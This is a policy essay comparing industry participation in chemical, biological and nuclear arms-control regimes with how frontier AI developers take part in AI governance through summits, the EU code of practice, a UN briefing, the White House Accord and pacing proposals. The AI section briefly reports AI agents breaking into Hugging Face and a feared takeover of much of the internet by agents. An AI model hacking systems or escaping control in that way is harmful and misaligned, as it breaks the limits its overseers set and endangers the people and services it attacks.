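In March 1989 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, announced that Australia would host a conference of governments and chemical companies on the trade in ingredients for chemical weapons. Both countries belonged to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls on such ingredients. Many non-aligned countries disliked these controls, which they thought would hold back their chemical industries while countries that already had chemical weapons kept them. Moss writes that the Australian government seriously considered cancelling the conference because the response was so unenthusiastic. Instead it renamed the event the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons and made support for the treaty its main purpose.

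Sixty-six governments attended that September, according to Bernauer. The companies represented made 95 percent of the world's chemicals and had until then been divided over inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. They jointly promised to work with governments for a global ban and asked for a treaty that protected free and non-discriminatory trade in chemicals, which was close to what the developing countries wanted. Libya and Syria boycotted the meeting, but both depended on foreign suppliers for the ingredients of chemical weapons, and European companies with links to Libya's programme joined the pledge.

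The pledge required little of the companies, but it came with two practical steps that were more useful. The American association announced that its members would voluntarily report suspicious orders to the government, and the companies set up an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators.

### Trial inspections

Governments held trial inspections while the chemical weapons treaty was still a draft. The United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had all done so by March 1989, according to *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989). In the American trial, officials from the government's arms control agency spent three days at an Akzo plant in West Virginia. West Germany reported to the Conference on Disarmament (1989) that it had chosen a multi-purpose plant that made one of the chemicals on the draft treaty's lists. Such a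 plant was a useful choice because equipment that makes several products in turn could also make a banned one between inspections. EER Systems Corporation, working for the American arms control agency, later analysed more than 40 national trials at military and civilian sites.

The trials provided practice in inspection techniques and got companies used to having inspectors on site. A manager who has been through a mock inspection can object to a particular step, such as photographing a control panel, and suggest another way to get the same information. British trials had an even larger effect on the treaty because they showed that a site could satisfy inspectors under managed access while keeping unrelated secrets covered. The United States moved towards this approach in 1991.

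National trials are better at measuring the burden on a plant than at showing whether inspectors would detect cheating. The inspectors came from the plant's own country, and the plant normally had nothing to hide. A harder trial would have used foreign inspectors and a plant told to conceal something.

### Writing the inspection rules

The American association formed a working group of senior executives from ten large companies, which met regularly with US officials. Company experts also advised the negotiators through the Geneva forum. The working group's chairman, Will Carpenter, claimed that they had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound.

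The treaty puts the most dangerous chemicals on three lists, called schedules, and applies lighter rules to chemicals that industry uses widely. A precursor is an ingredient from which a weapon can be made. The table's American numbers are those Senator Joseph Biden gave at an April 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Its account of the rules comes from the Office of Technology Assessment.

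| Chemicals | Yearly amount that must be reported | Notice of a routine inspection | Longest routine inspection | Americans affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and their final precursors | 100 grams | 24 hours | Agreed for each site | 11 facilities |
| Schedule 2: possible agents and other key precursors | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours | Fewer than 35 facilities |
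| Schedule 3: old agents and widely used precursors | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | About 100 facilities |
| Other organic chemicals | 30 or 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | Up to 1,800 companies |

Biden credited the industry's advice for the thresholds and exemptions, which spare most small firms. Oil refineries and makers of explosives or polymers (the raw material of plastics) have no obligations. Inspectors may make no more than two routine visits a year to any site outside Schedule 1.

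In June 1991 the American industry association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their precursors, including plants that did not handle the listed chemicals. This reversed the American association's position of 1987. Most of the plants handling listed chemicals were in Western countries, so a wider system would share the burden with foreign competitors, and any one plant would have a low chance of being inspected. The proposal served the companies' interests, but it would also have made it harder for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory. Their support for such broad inspections suggests that they had not simply captured the negotiation.

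The US government at first liked the idea, then realised that it would open several sensitive military sites to routine inspection, and negotiated a narrower rule. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower rule. The final treaty covers more plants than the earlier drafts but fewer than the companies had offered.

Governments also weakened the challenge inspection, in which one country can demand a check on any site in another. The United States proposed in 1984 that inspectors could go anywhere at any time. It dropped this proposal in April 1991, and Moss reports that some people attributed the change to fear of revealing the materials used in stealth aircraft. Industry representatives, however, endorsed inspections at any time and place. This suggests that defence ministries are a more likely source of the treaty's weak points than industry.

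### The Senate debate of 1997

The United States signed the treaty in 1993 but needed the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify it. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the treaty and disputed the claim that business supported it. He said the association represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who argued that big companies cope easily with regulation, which protects them from smaller competitors.

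The Clinton administration replied with lower numbers. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, put the total at about 2,000 companies, of which some 1,800 would only have to tick a box showing how much they produced. A second trade association, with more than 260 members, most of them small, also backed ratification.

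Helms was right that the Chemical Manufacturers Association represented few of the affected companies, at most a tenth by either side's count, but its members owned most of the plants that inspectors would visit. Small firms had a stronger complaint about paperwork, since the Office of Technology Assessment had accepted that reporting would be proportionately harder for them. A government that consults an industry association should therefore ask how much of the hazard its members control and how many affected firms don't belong to it.

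The association told senators that it had helped to write the rules and could accept them. It also warned that staying out of the treaty could put $600 million a year in sales at risk. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. Eight more votes against would have defeated it, and organised opposition from chemical companies might well have produced them. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that support from industry and civil society was critical to ratification in many countries. As a former official of the treaty's inspectorate, he may be inclined to stress such partnerships, but the American vote supports his claim.

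Congress then weakened the treaty in the law that put it into effect. The Congressional Research Service (2002) describes two provisions added in committee. One lets the president block a challenge inspection, and the other forbids inspectors to send chemical samples abroad for analysis. They were meant to protect national security and trade secrets. Supporters of the treaty feared that other countries would copy the provisions.

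### What industry gained and what the treaty lost

*Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Manley, 2002) reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague, carried out more than 1,200 inspections in over 50 countries in the treaty's first five years. Companies opened their plants to help train inspectors. As of 2015, they also had a permanent channel of communication with the OPCW through a joint steering committee and a coordination group, according to *Partner*, a web page of the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA).

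The International Council of Chemical Associations, which represents about 80 percent of world chemical production, gave the industry's view of the system in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the treaty's 2008 review conference. The paper reported no major problems with how the OPCW protected business secrets. This is strong evidence that the safeguards worked, because industrial espionage had been the companies' main fear in 1993 and they had the most reason to complain. Companies also kept their foreign markets and gained a reputation for good citizenship.

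The American association attached conditions to its support for the treaty in 1987, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that companies could turn against the treaty if inspections became too burdensome. The same paper's claim that the industry gave "full and unconditional support" throughout the negotiations is therefore inaccurate.

The treaty's losses are harder to see. The council describes routine inspections as a way to build confidence, not to detect violations, and argues that governments should use challenge inspections when they suspect cheating. Yet the Office of Technology Assessment had listed detecting violations among the system's main purposes. No government asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. If routine inspections aren't meant to find cheating and no government requests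 challenge inspections, a secret programme in a civilian plant has a good chance of going undetected.

The council also saw many unsolved technical problems with sampling, didn't think solving them was a top priority, and wanted plants to have some choice in how they met a request for samples. Companies have good reasons to want that choice, including safety and trade secrets, but a plant that was cheating would want it too. The OPCW should treat the industry's advice on how to take a sample as expert knowledge, but keep in mind that the industry has an interest in whether one is taken.

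Companies have sometimes asked for more enforcement as well. In 2008 the council complained that over half the member states hadn't passed the laws the treaty requires, which left some plants undeclared. It also objected that national rules on mixtures varied widely. One country might exempt a product that was up to 80 percent listed chemical, while another exempted none. Firms that already obey a rule don't like competing with firms that escape it, so an inspectorate can get their help against governments that are slow to act.

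### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add some. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text under which countries would declare certain laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them at random, and governments could vote to investigate a suspected violation. On 25 July the American delegate, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the text even if others agreed to change it, and the negotiations collapsed.

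PhRMA, the American drug companies' association, had lobbied against much of this. It opposed routine and random visits, and would accept an investigation only after a specific accusation and a vote by governments to allow it. It also wanted the company under inspection to have the final say on what was confidential.

Drug companies had more to fear from inspectors than chemical companies did. A sample from a chemical plant may reveal a formula, but a few cells on a swab from a drug plant can be enough for a competitor to grow the microbe that the company uses to make its product. A vaccine maker could also lose the public's trust if people heard that weapons inspectors had visited, even if the inspectors found nothing.

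The chemical treaty's solutions didn't transfer easily to biological weapons. Its thresholds work because an army needs tonnes of nerve gas, so a plant that makes a few kilograms of a common precursor poses little threat. Microbes multiply, so a small stock can become a large one within days, and a plant can clean its tanks quickly between products. A threshold low enough to be useful would cover a huge number of harmless laboratories.

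These were real difficulties, but the US government's own reasons for opposing the protocol probably mattered more than PhRMA's opposition. Mahley argued that the protocol wouldn't help to catch violators and would put American security and business secrets at risk. Six weeks after his speech, the *New York Times* reported on secret American research into defence against biological weapons. In one project, officials had built a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether a terrorist could do it. The government had good reason to keep foreign visitors away from such work.

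European drug companies shared many of the American companies' objections, yet the European Union supported the protocol to the end. This is rough evidence that industry's opposition wasn't decisive. But the American companies gave the Bush administration a respectable argument for refusing, and under President Clinton the American delegation had already resisted random visits, much as PhRMA wanted. The companies would bear more of the responsibility if records showed that the Clinton administration would have accepted random visits without PhRMA's objections.

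The industry's role might have been different if the US government had wanted a treaty. Britain, Canada and other countries held practice visits at biological plants and reported that they could protect commercial secrets. The US government did far less to test the draft rules at private plants, so few of the American companies arguing about the procedure had experienced it.

The convention still has no inspectors in 2026. Governments reopened the subject in December 2022 by setting up a working group that covers verification, among other topics. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before the next review conference, which is due by 2027. Proposals for bodies to review new science and organise assistance came closer to agreement than any proposal on inspections. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead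 an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. Software might help sort through declarations or trade records, but someone would still have to decide which companies must supply the data and who may visit them.

### Mines and the Baruch Plan

Private interests influenced a proposal for international control of nuclear technology before there was much of a nuclear industry to consult. Zaidi and Dafoe note that in the 1940s the technology existed in only a few places and its economic value was unclear. But mining companies already owned uranium deposits.

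Baruch returned much of the mining and refining to private firms and left the proposed international authority with "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a vaguer word than ownership. One of his advisers, Fred Searls, was an executive of the Newmont Mining Corporation and knew the business. The change had a practical case behind it, because uranium often occurs alongside other metals, and an authority that owned every deposit would have had to run many ordinary mines.

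But a mining executive on Baruch's team was advising on whether mining companies should lose their property. Leaving mines in private hands would have made control harder, because the authority would have had to check mines it could otherwise have run itself. Chemical companies also got favourable terms, but they argued for them openly, and governments could reject their requests.

### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

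In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a year American electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. A team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant, watches people work and gives the plant a confidential score. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest. The industry's insurer also uses the scores to set premiums, so a bad score raises a company's premiums.

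After Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators believed that another accident anywhere in the country could close every plant, so they had an unusual reason to care about each other's mistakes. They also had little to lose by sharing what they knew, because most electricity companies then had local monopolies.

Pressure from other companies had limits, though. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with too little effect. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's directors criticising its management, and the top executives left within months. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, concluded that its influence depended partly on the regulator's backing.

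The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led operators to extend the idea to other countries. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, when the Cold War still made such visits between East and West unusual. WANO is weaker than INPO because no single regulator or insurer backs it in every country. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member, but membership didn't prevent the accident there in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how staff ran a plant, not on whether its design could survive a large tsunami. After the accident, WANO widened the scope of its reviews.

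Mutual inspection is much better suited to preventing accidents than to detecting weapons programs. A company that runs a reactor badly usually still wants to avoid a meltdown, so it has some reason to be honest with inspectors. But a government secretly diverting nuclear material wants to deceive them, and may have ordered the company to help.

### Industry at the Nuclear Security Summits

Between 2010 and 2016 President Obama and other leaders held four summits on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Companies held conferences alongside the summits and issued statements, but they didn't negotiate with the leaders. Governments therefore kept control of decisions, and officials still had access to the firms that guarded much of the civilian material. This arrangement also left companies free to promise only what suited them. The summits hardly addressed military programmes, which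 held most of the world's weapons-usable material.

The most concrete results came where governments needed particular companies to change how they worked. Some producers of medical isotopes, which doctors use in scans, relied on uranium enriched enough for a bomb. At the Seoul summit in 2012, Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United States announced a plan to move European production to less enriched uranium by 2015, subject to approval by regulators. The last large European producer didn't complete the change until 2023. The delay was partly technical, because hospitals still needed isotopes while producers changed their processes. The United States also had some leverage, because it supplied much of the highly enriched uranium and Congress had passed a law to phase out those exports.

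### When including an inspected industry works

A few cases can't prove a general rule, but these show that industry support can't make up for governments' unwillingness to agree. The chemical talks had dragged on for years before Soviet policy changed, and most of the industry's useful work came afterwards. Moss doubts that the United States and the Soviet Union would have agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons without Mikhail Gorbachev or someone like him. The American government was unwilling to agree in the biological weapons talks, and more helpful drug companies probably couldn't have changed its mind. In the 1946 nuclear talks, neither great power was ready to accept the other's terms.

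Companies also cooperate more readily when refusing would hurt their business. Chemical exporters faced trade restrictions, American reactor operators could be shut down by their regulator, and isotope producers could lose their uranium. Drug companies risked no comparable loss if the biological protocol failed. Governments therefore shouldn't rely on goodwill, although companies often cite it as their motive. They should write a credible penalty for staying out into the text before asking companies for help with the details. They did this with the chemical treaty, whose trade restrictions were in the text in time for the ratification debates.

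Companies also care whether their competitors carry the same burden. Equal treatment was one of the main attractions of the wider inspections that chemical companies proposed in 1991. It mattered less to American electricity companies, which hardly competed, so it may be essential only in industries where a company could profit from a rival's inspection.

Practice visits seem to help, but they aren't enough. The biological protocol failed even though several governments had held them. Practice visits are most useful for separating objections that a better procedure can resolve from objections to being inspected at all. If a company still refuses after a successful trial at a similar plant, it probably objects to inspection itself, and negotiators can stop rewriting the procedure to please it.

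The last condition is that someone outside the industry decides how strict the inspections will be and what their results mean. The chemical treaty formally meets it, since governments voted on the text and the OPCW employs the inspectors, but the industry has had a lot of room to get its way on routine visits because governments haven't used the stronger tool, challenge inspections. INPO met the condition only when the regulator stepped in at Peach Bottom. Baruch's team didn't meet it in 1946, because a mining executive helped decide how far an international authority would control the mines.

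## Including companies that develop AI

Governments know much less about advanced AI than they knew about nerve gas when they wrote the chemical weapons treaty. A frontier AI developer has its models' weights and test results, owns or rents the computers, and employs most of the people who understand how it trained the models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, much of the evidence about what they were trying to do was on OpenAI's systems.

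A government can still stop a release with a single letter, without the company's agreement. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw two models from public use. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and the government lifted the controls by the end of the month. But to find out whether a model is safe, a government needs access to the model and help from the people who trained it.

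Developers' participation is suspect because they profit from the technology and can choose which of its dangers to discuss. The media scholar Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was beating its rivals and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

Governments have tried four ways of including developers since 2023, and the companies' obligations differed a lot between them.

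| Form | What the companies did | What happens if they break their word |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Attended, and made voluntary promises | Bad publicity |
| EU code of practice, 2024–2025 | Commented on drafts, met the drafters and chose whether to sign | Possible fines under the law behind the code |
| UN Security Council briefing, 2026 | Gave speeches | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Signed a one-page statement with the president | Bad publicity, and perhaps a law later |

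### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain invited about forty companies and industry bodies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Nvidia, to the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with the main Western developers that state institutes should test new models before and after release.

The companies were slow to act on the agreement. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only major laboratory to have given Britain's new AI Safety Institute anything like access to models before release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The agreement set no deadline and didn't define how much access an institute should get, so it is hard to say that any company broke it.

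The promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies, and later twenty, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set out which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't, it would not develop or release the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. All twelve were Seoul signatories, so the other eight had apparently published nothing that METR counted.

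Publishing a framework is also the easiest part to check. Outsiders can see whether a company has published one, but because each company sets its own threshold, they can't tell whether it would stop. The disclosures can be disputed too. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

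The Paris summit of February 2025 had more than a thousand participants and focused on investment and the benefits of AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the meeting a missed opportunity. At the New Delhi summit a year later, developers promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages. Both promises are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers have neglected, but neither would make a company delay a dangerous model.

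Over time, the hosts admitted more people to the summits but asked less of the companies on catastrophic risk. Governments' priorities probably explain the weaker demands better than the longer guest lists do, since by 2025 many governments wanted data centres more than restrictions. Still, changing the host and subject every year makes it hard to follow up on old promises. The hosts at Paris or New Delhi could have opened by publishing a list of who had kept their promises from Seoul.

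### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter duties on those whose models could cause harm on a very large scale. The act leaves out much of the detail, so the European Commission organised the writing of a code of practice that explains how to comply. Companies that choose not to sign the code must still comply with the act.

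Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process in September 2024, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups and wrote the text. Companies could argue for changes at every stage but didn't decide on the wording. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final code that July.

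The model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. This made sense, because a thousand people can't usefully discuss how to log a training run, and companies speak more freely about their methods when their rivals aren't present. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the providers had privileged access while other participants had little chance to speak. The organisers could have answered much of this complaint by publishing a summary of each workshop, with trade secrets removed, before the next draft.

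The drafts changed in ways that campaigners disliked. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that providers of the most capable models had to assess to a list they could choose to consider. The safety and security section had sixteen commitments in that draft and ten in the final version, though this didn't necessarily weaken it, since the chairs merged some of them. The final code still requires providers to assess four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions, such as when a company can show that a model is as safe as one that has already passed.

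These changes are consistent with companies having weakened the code, but also with the chairs' view that the early drafts were too long. Anyone can compare the published drafts, but without a full record of what each company asked for, nobody outside the process can tell how much those requests changed the text.

Companies complained too. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms asked the EU to delay parts of the act by two years. They included the head of Mistral, a French developer, though the company later signed the code. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rules on copyright.

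By 1 August 2025, twenty-six companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer had. Meta refused to sign. This weakened the code less than it would have weakened a purely voluntary scheme, because Meta must still comply with the act and find its own way of showing that it does. From August 2026, the act lets the Commission fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

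This is the best of the four forms as a model for an international agreement. It used the companies' knowledge without needing their consent, and it applies to any developer that wants to sell in Europe. But it depends on a large market and a legislature that has already passed a law, and a new treaty would not have either at the start.

### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the UN Security Council along with Amodei and Clément Delangue, who co-founded Hugging Face. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes Altman saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards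 for testing models, better verification and a way to report serious incidents internationally.

The Council invites outside briefers under Rule 39 of its procedure, as it did at its first meeting on AI in July 2023, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*. These briefers supply information but do not draft or vote. Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, had already briefed the Council in 2023, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in 2024. The speakers expected a year later, however, included no one from a company. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named only the Secretary-General and two academics, one of them Bengio.

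Bengio's speaking again in 2026 improved the meeting. The executives described a race that no company could leave on its own. Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he told the Council not to accept this description, because the race was "the product of choices" made by the companies themselves. A government that heard only the executives might have concluded that it had to give them something before they could slow down.

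A company gives up almost nothing by giving a briefing. Amodei pledged that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe, but Anthropic decides what is necessary. The pledge is on the public record, and a delegate could ask Amodei about it if he returns.

The speeches didn't bring the governments any closer to agreement. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation limited to sharing good practice, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation and ways to respond to emergencies across borders. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. So the executives were asking for international standards that their own government didn't want. This makes it slightly more likely that they meant what they said, although a company can safely ask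 for a rule it expects governments to refuse.

### The White House Accord

Six days after the Council meeting, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It is a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording, which asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models for four layers of control:

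- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord acknowledges that governments might later turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine.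 The accord also lacks the strongest promise made at Seoul, which was not to develop a model whose risks the company couldn't control.

The government has since added dates. Officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date. An auditor could start work a month before it has minimum standards to audit against, and a committee could hold its first review on the day the standards are due. It would be more useful for the companies to publish the standards first, even if that delayed the review until March.

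Smaller developers complain instead that the largest firms are helping to write rules that the rest can't see. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed the regulation of frontier models at the White House in early August. If only the largest developers know what the government expects of a model, smaller ones may fail tests they had no chance to prepare for.

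The government may now hear from more people. Its new Super Intelligence Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Force's report is due within 120 days of the announcement on 4 October, or by about the start of February. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and plan many investigations of technology companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A congressional committee can demand documents under oath, and could learn more about whether companies are keeping the accord than anyone could learn through the accord's own terms.

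### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei's request goes beyond anything in the accord. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to control it. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved agents could do together. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

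Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of other developers. He wasn't asking anyone to stop training models altogether.

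Other companies' responses were warm but mostly vague. Altman agreed with the need to slow down and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that this doesn't commit him to any particular policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't endorse the call, and argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

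In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and rules on the overall pace of progress. Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Why a company might ask for rules

If developers are sincere, they should make sacrifices before anyone forces them to. Anthropic did this to some extent by inviting evaluators in, and OpenAI followed. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. The best evidence of sincerity would be a company holding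 back a finished product for months, at a visible loss to itself, while a rival released one.

A sincere company can have a good reason not to slow down first, because investors may punish it more if its rivals don't have to slow down too. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge told Clubic that companies sometimes ask for regulation to restrain themselves because they aren't sure the financial markets would back caution ahead of a share listing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for listings. On this account, they are sincere but won't act alone, and a binding rule would help them. But Bengio's answer still applies, because each company chose to join the race and keeps choosing to stay in it.

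Rivals and officials prefer the explanation that companies are seeking a competitive advantage. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, described Amodei's plan as another attempt by established Silicon Valley companies to shape the rules, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies Stigler's theory of regulatory capture to Amodei's essay.

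How well this explanation fits depends on the rule. Audits and risk reports cost a small developer roughly as much as a large one, so they burden small developers more and protect the leading companies. A speed limit on the most capable models holds back the leading companies while the others catch up. Amodei asked for both kinds of rule. If Anthropic lobbied hard for the audits and let the speed limit drop out of the bill, that would suggest it mainly wanted protection from competitors. Lobbying hard for the speed limit and letting the audits drop out would be hard to explain as self-interest.

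If companies were motivated by fear of liability, they would want a law that shields those who obey it. But in November Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws. He did, however, want companies to be liable only for harms caused by a failure to take reasonable care, which is easier on them than being liable for any harm their models cause.

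OpenAI's position fits the liability explanation a little better. The company supports a federal framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Their draft, released in June, would require audits twice a year and allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, but it would also block, for three years, state laws on developing AI models. OpenAI may just want to avoid fifty sets of rules, but the block would also spare it any state rules stricter than the federal ones.

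How soon a company's proposals could take effect also matters. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that the blueprint's apparent list of duties is really a sequence, in which evaluations and audits depend on steps that the blueprint doesn't mention. A developer could sincerely support every duty on such a list without having to meet any of them for years.

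Each of these explanations is probably true of some companies and some proposals. A negotiator can use a company's advice without choosing between them, by asking who each clause would burden and whether a new company could comply with it. Companies' requests, like employees' warnings, deserve more trust when they go against the interests of the people making them.

### Competition law

Coordination between developers can conflict with laws against cartels. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is the classic offence. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a promise among developers to slow down could count as such an agreement, and that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover it.

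The legal risk depends on what the companies coordinate. In 2014 the American authorities said firms could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking competition law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing warnings about AI, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks and didn't need an exemption. Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. These positions are compatible, because Lehane was describing cooperation on safety and Amodei also wanted limits on speed.

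Lawyers disagree about those limits. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run and is therefore lawful. Bergmayer thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented slower releases as a side effect of common safety tests. The European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaning up exhaust fumes about a billion dollars for agreeing not to do better than the law required. AI developers could make the same mistake if they turned a minimum safety standard into a maximum.

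American officials have little sympathy for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. His suspicion is harder for companies to deal with because his agency has not told them what is allowed. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, reports that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

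Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. The exemption would help engineers warn each other, but it wouldn't permit companies to agree to slow down.

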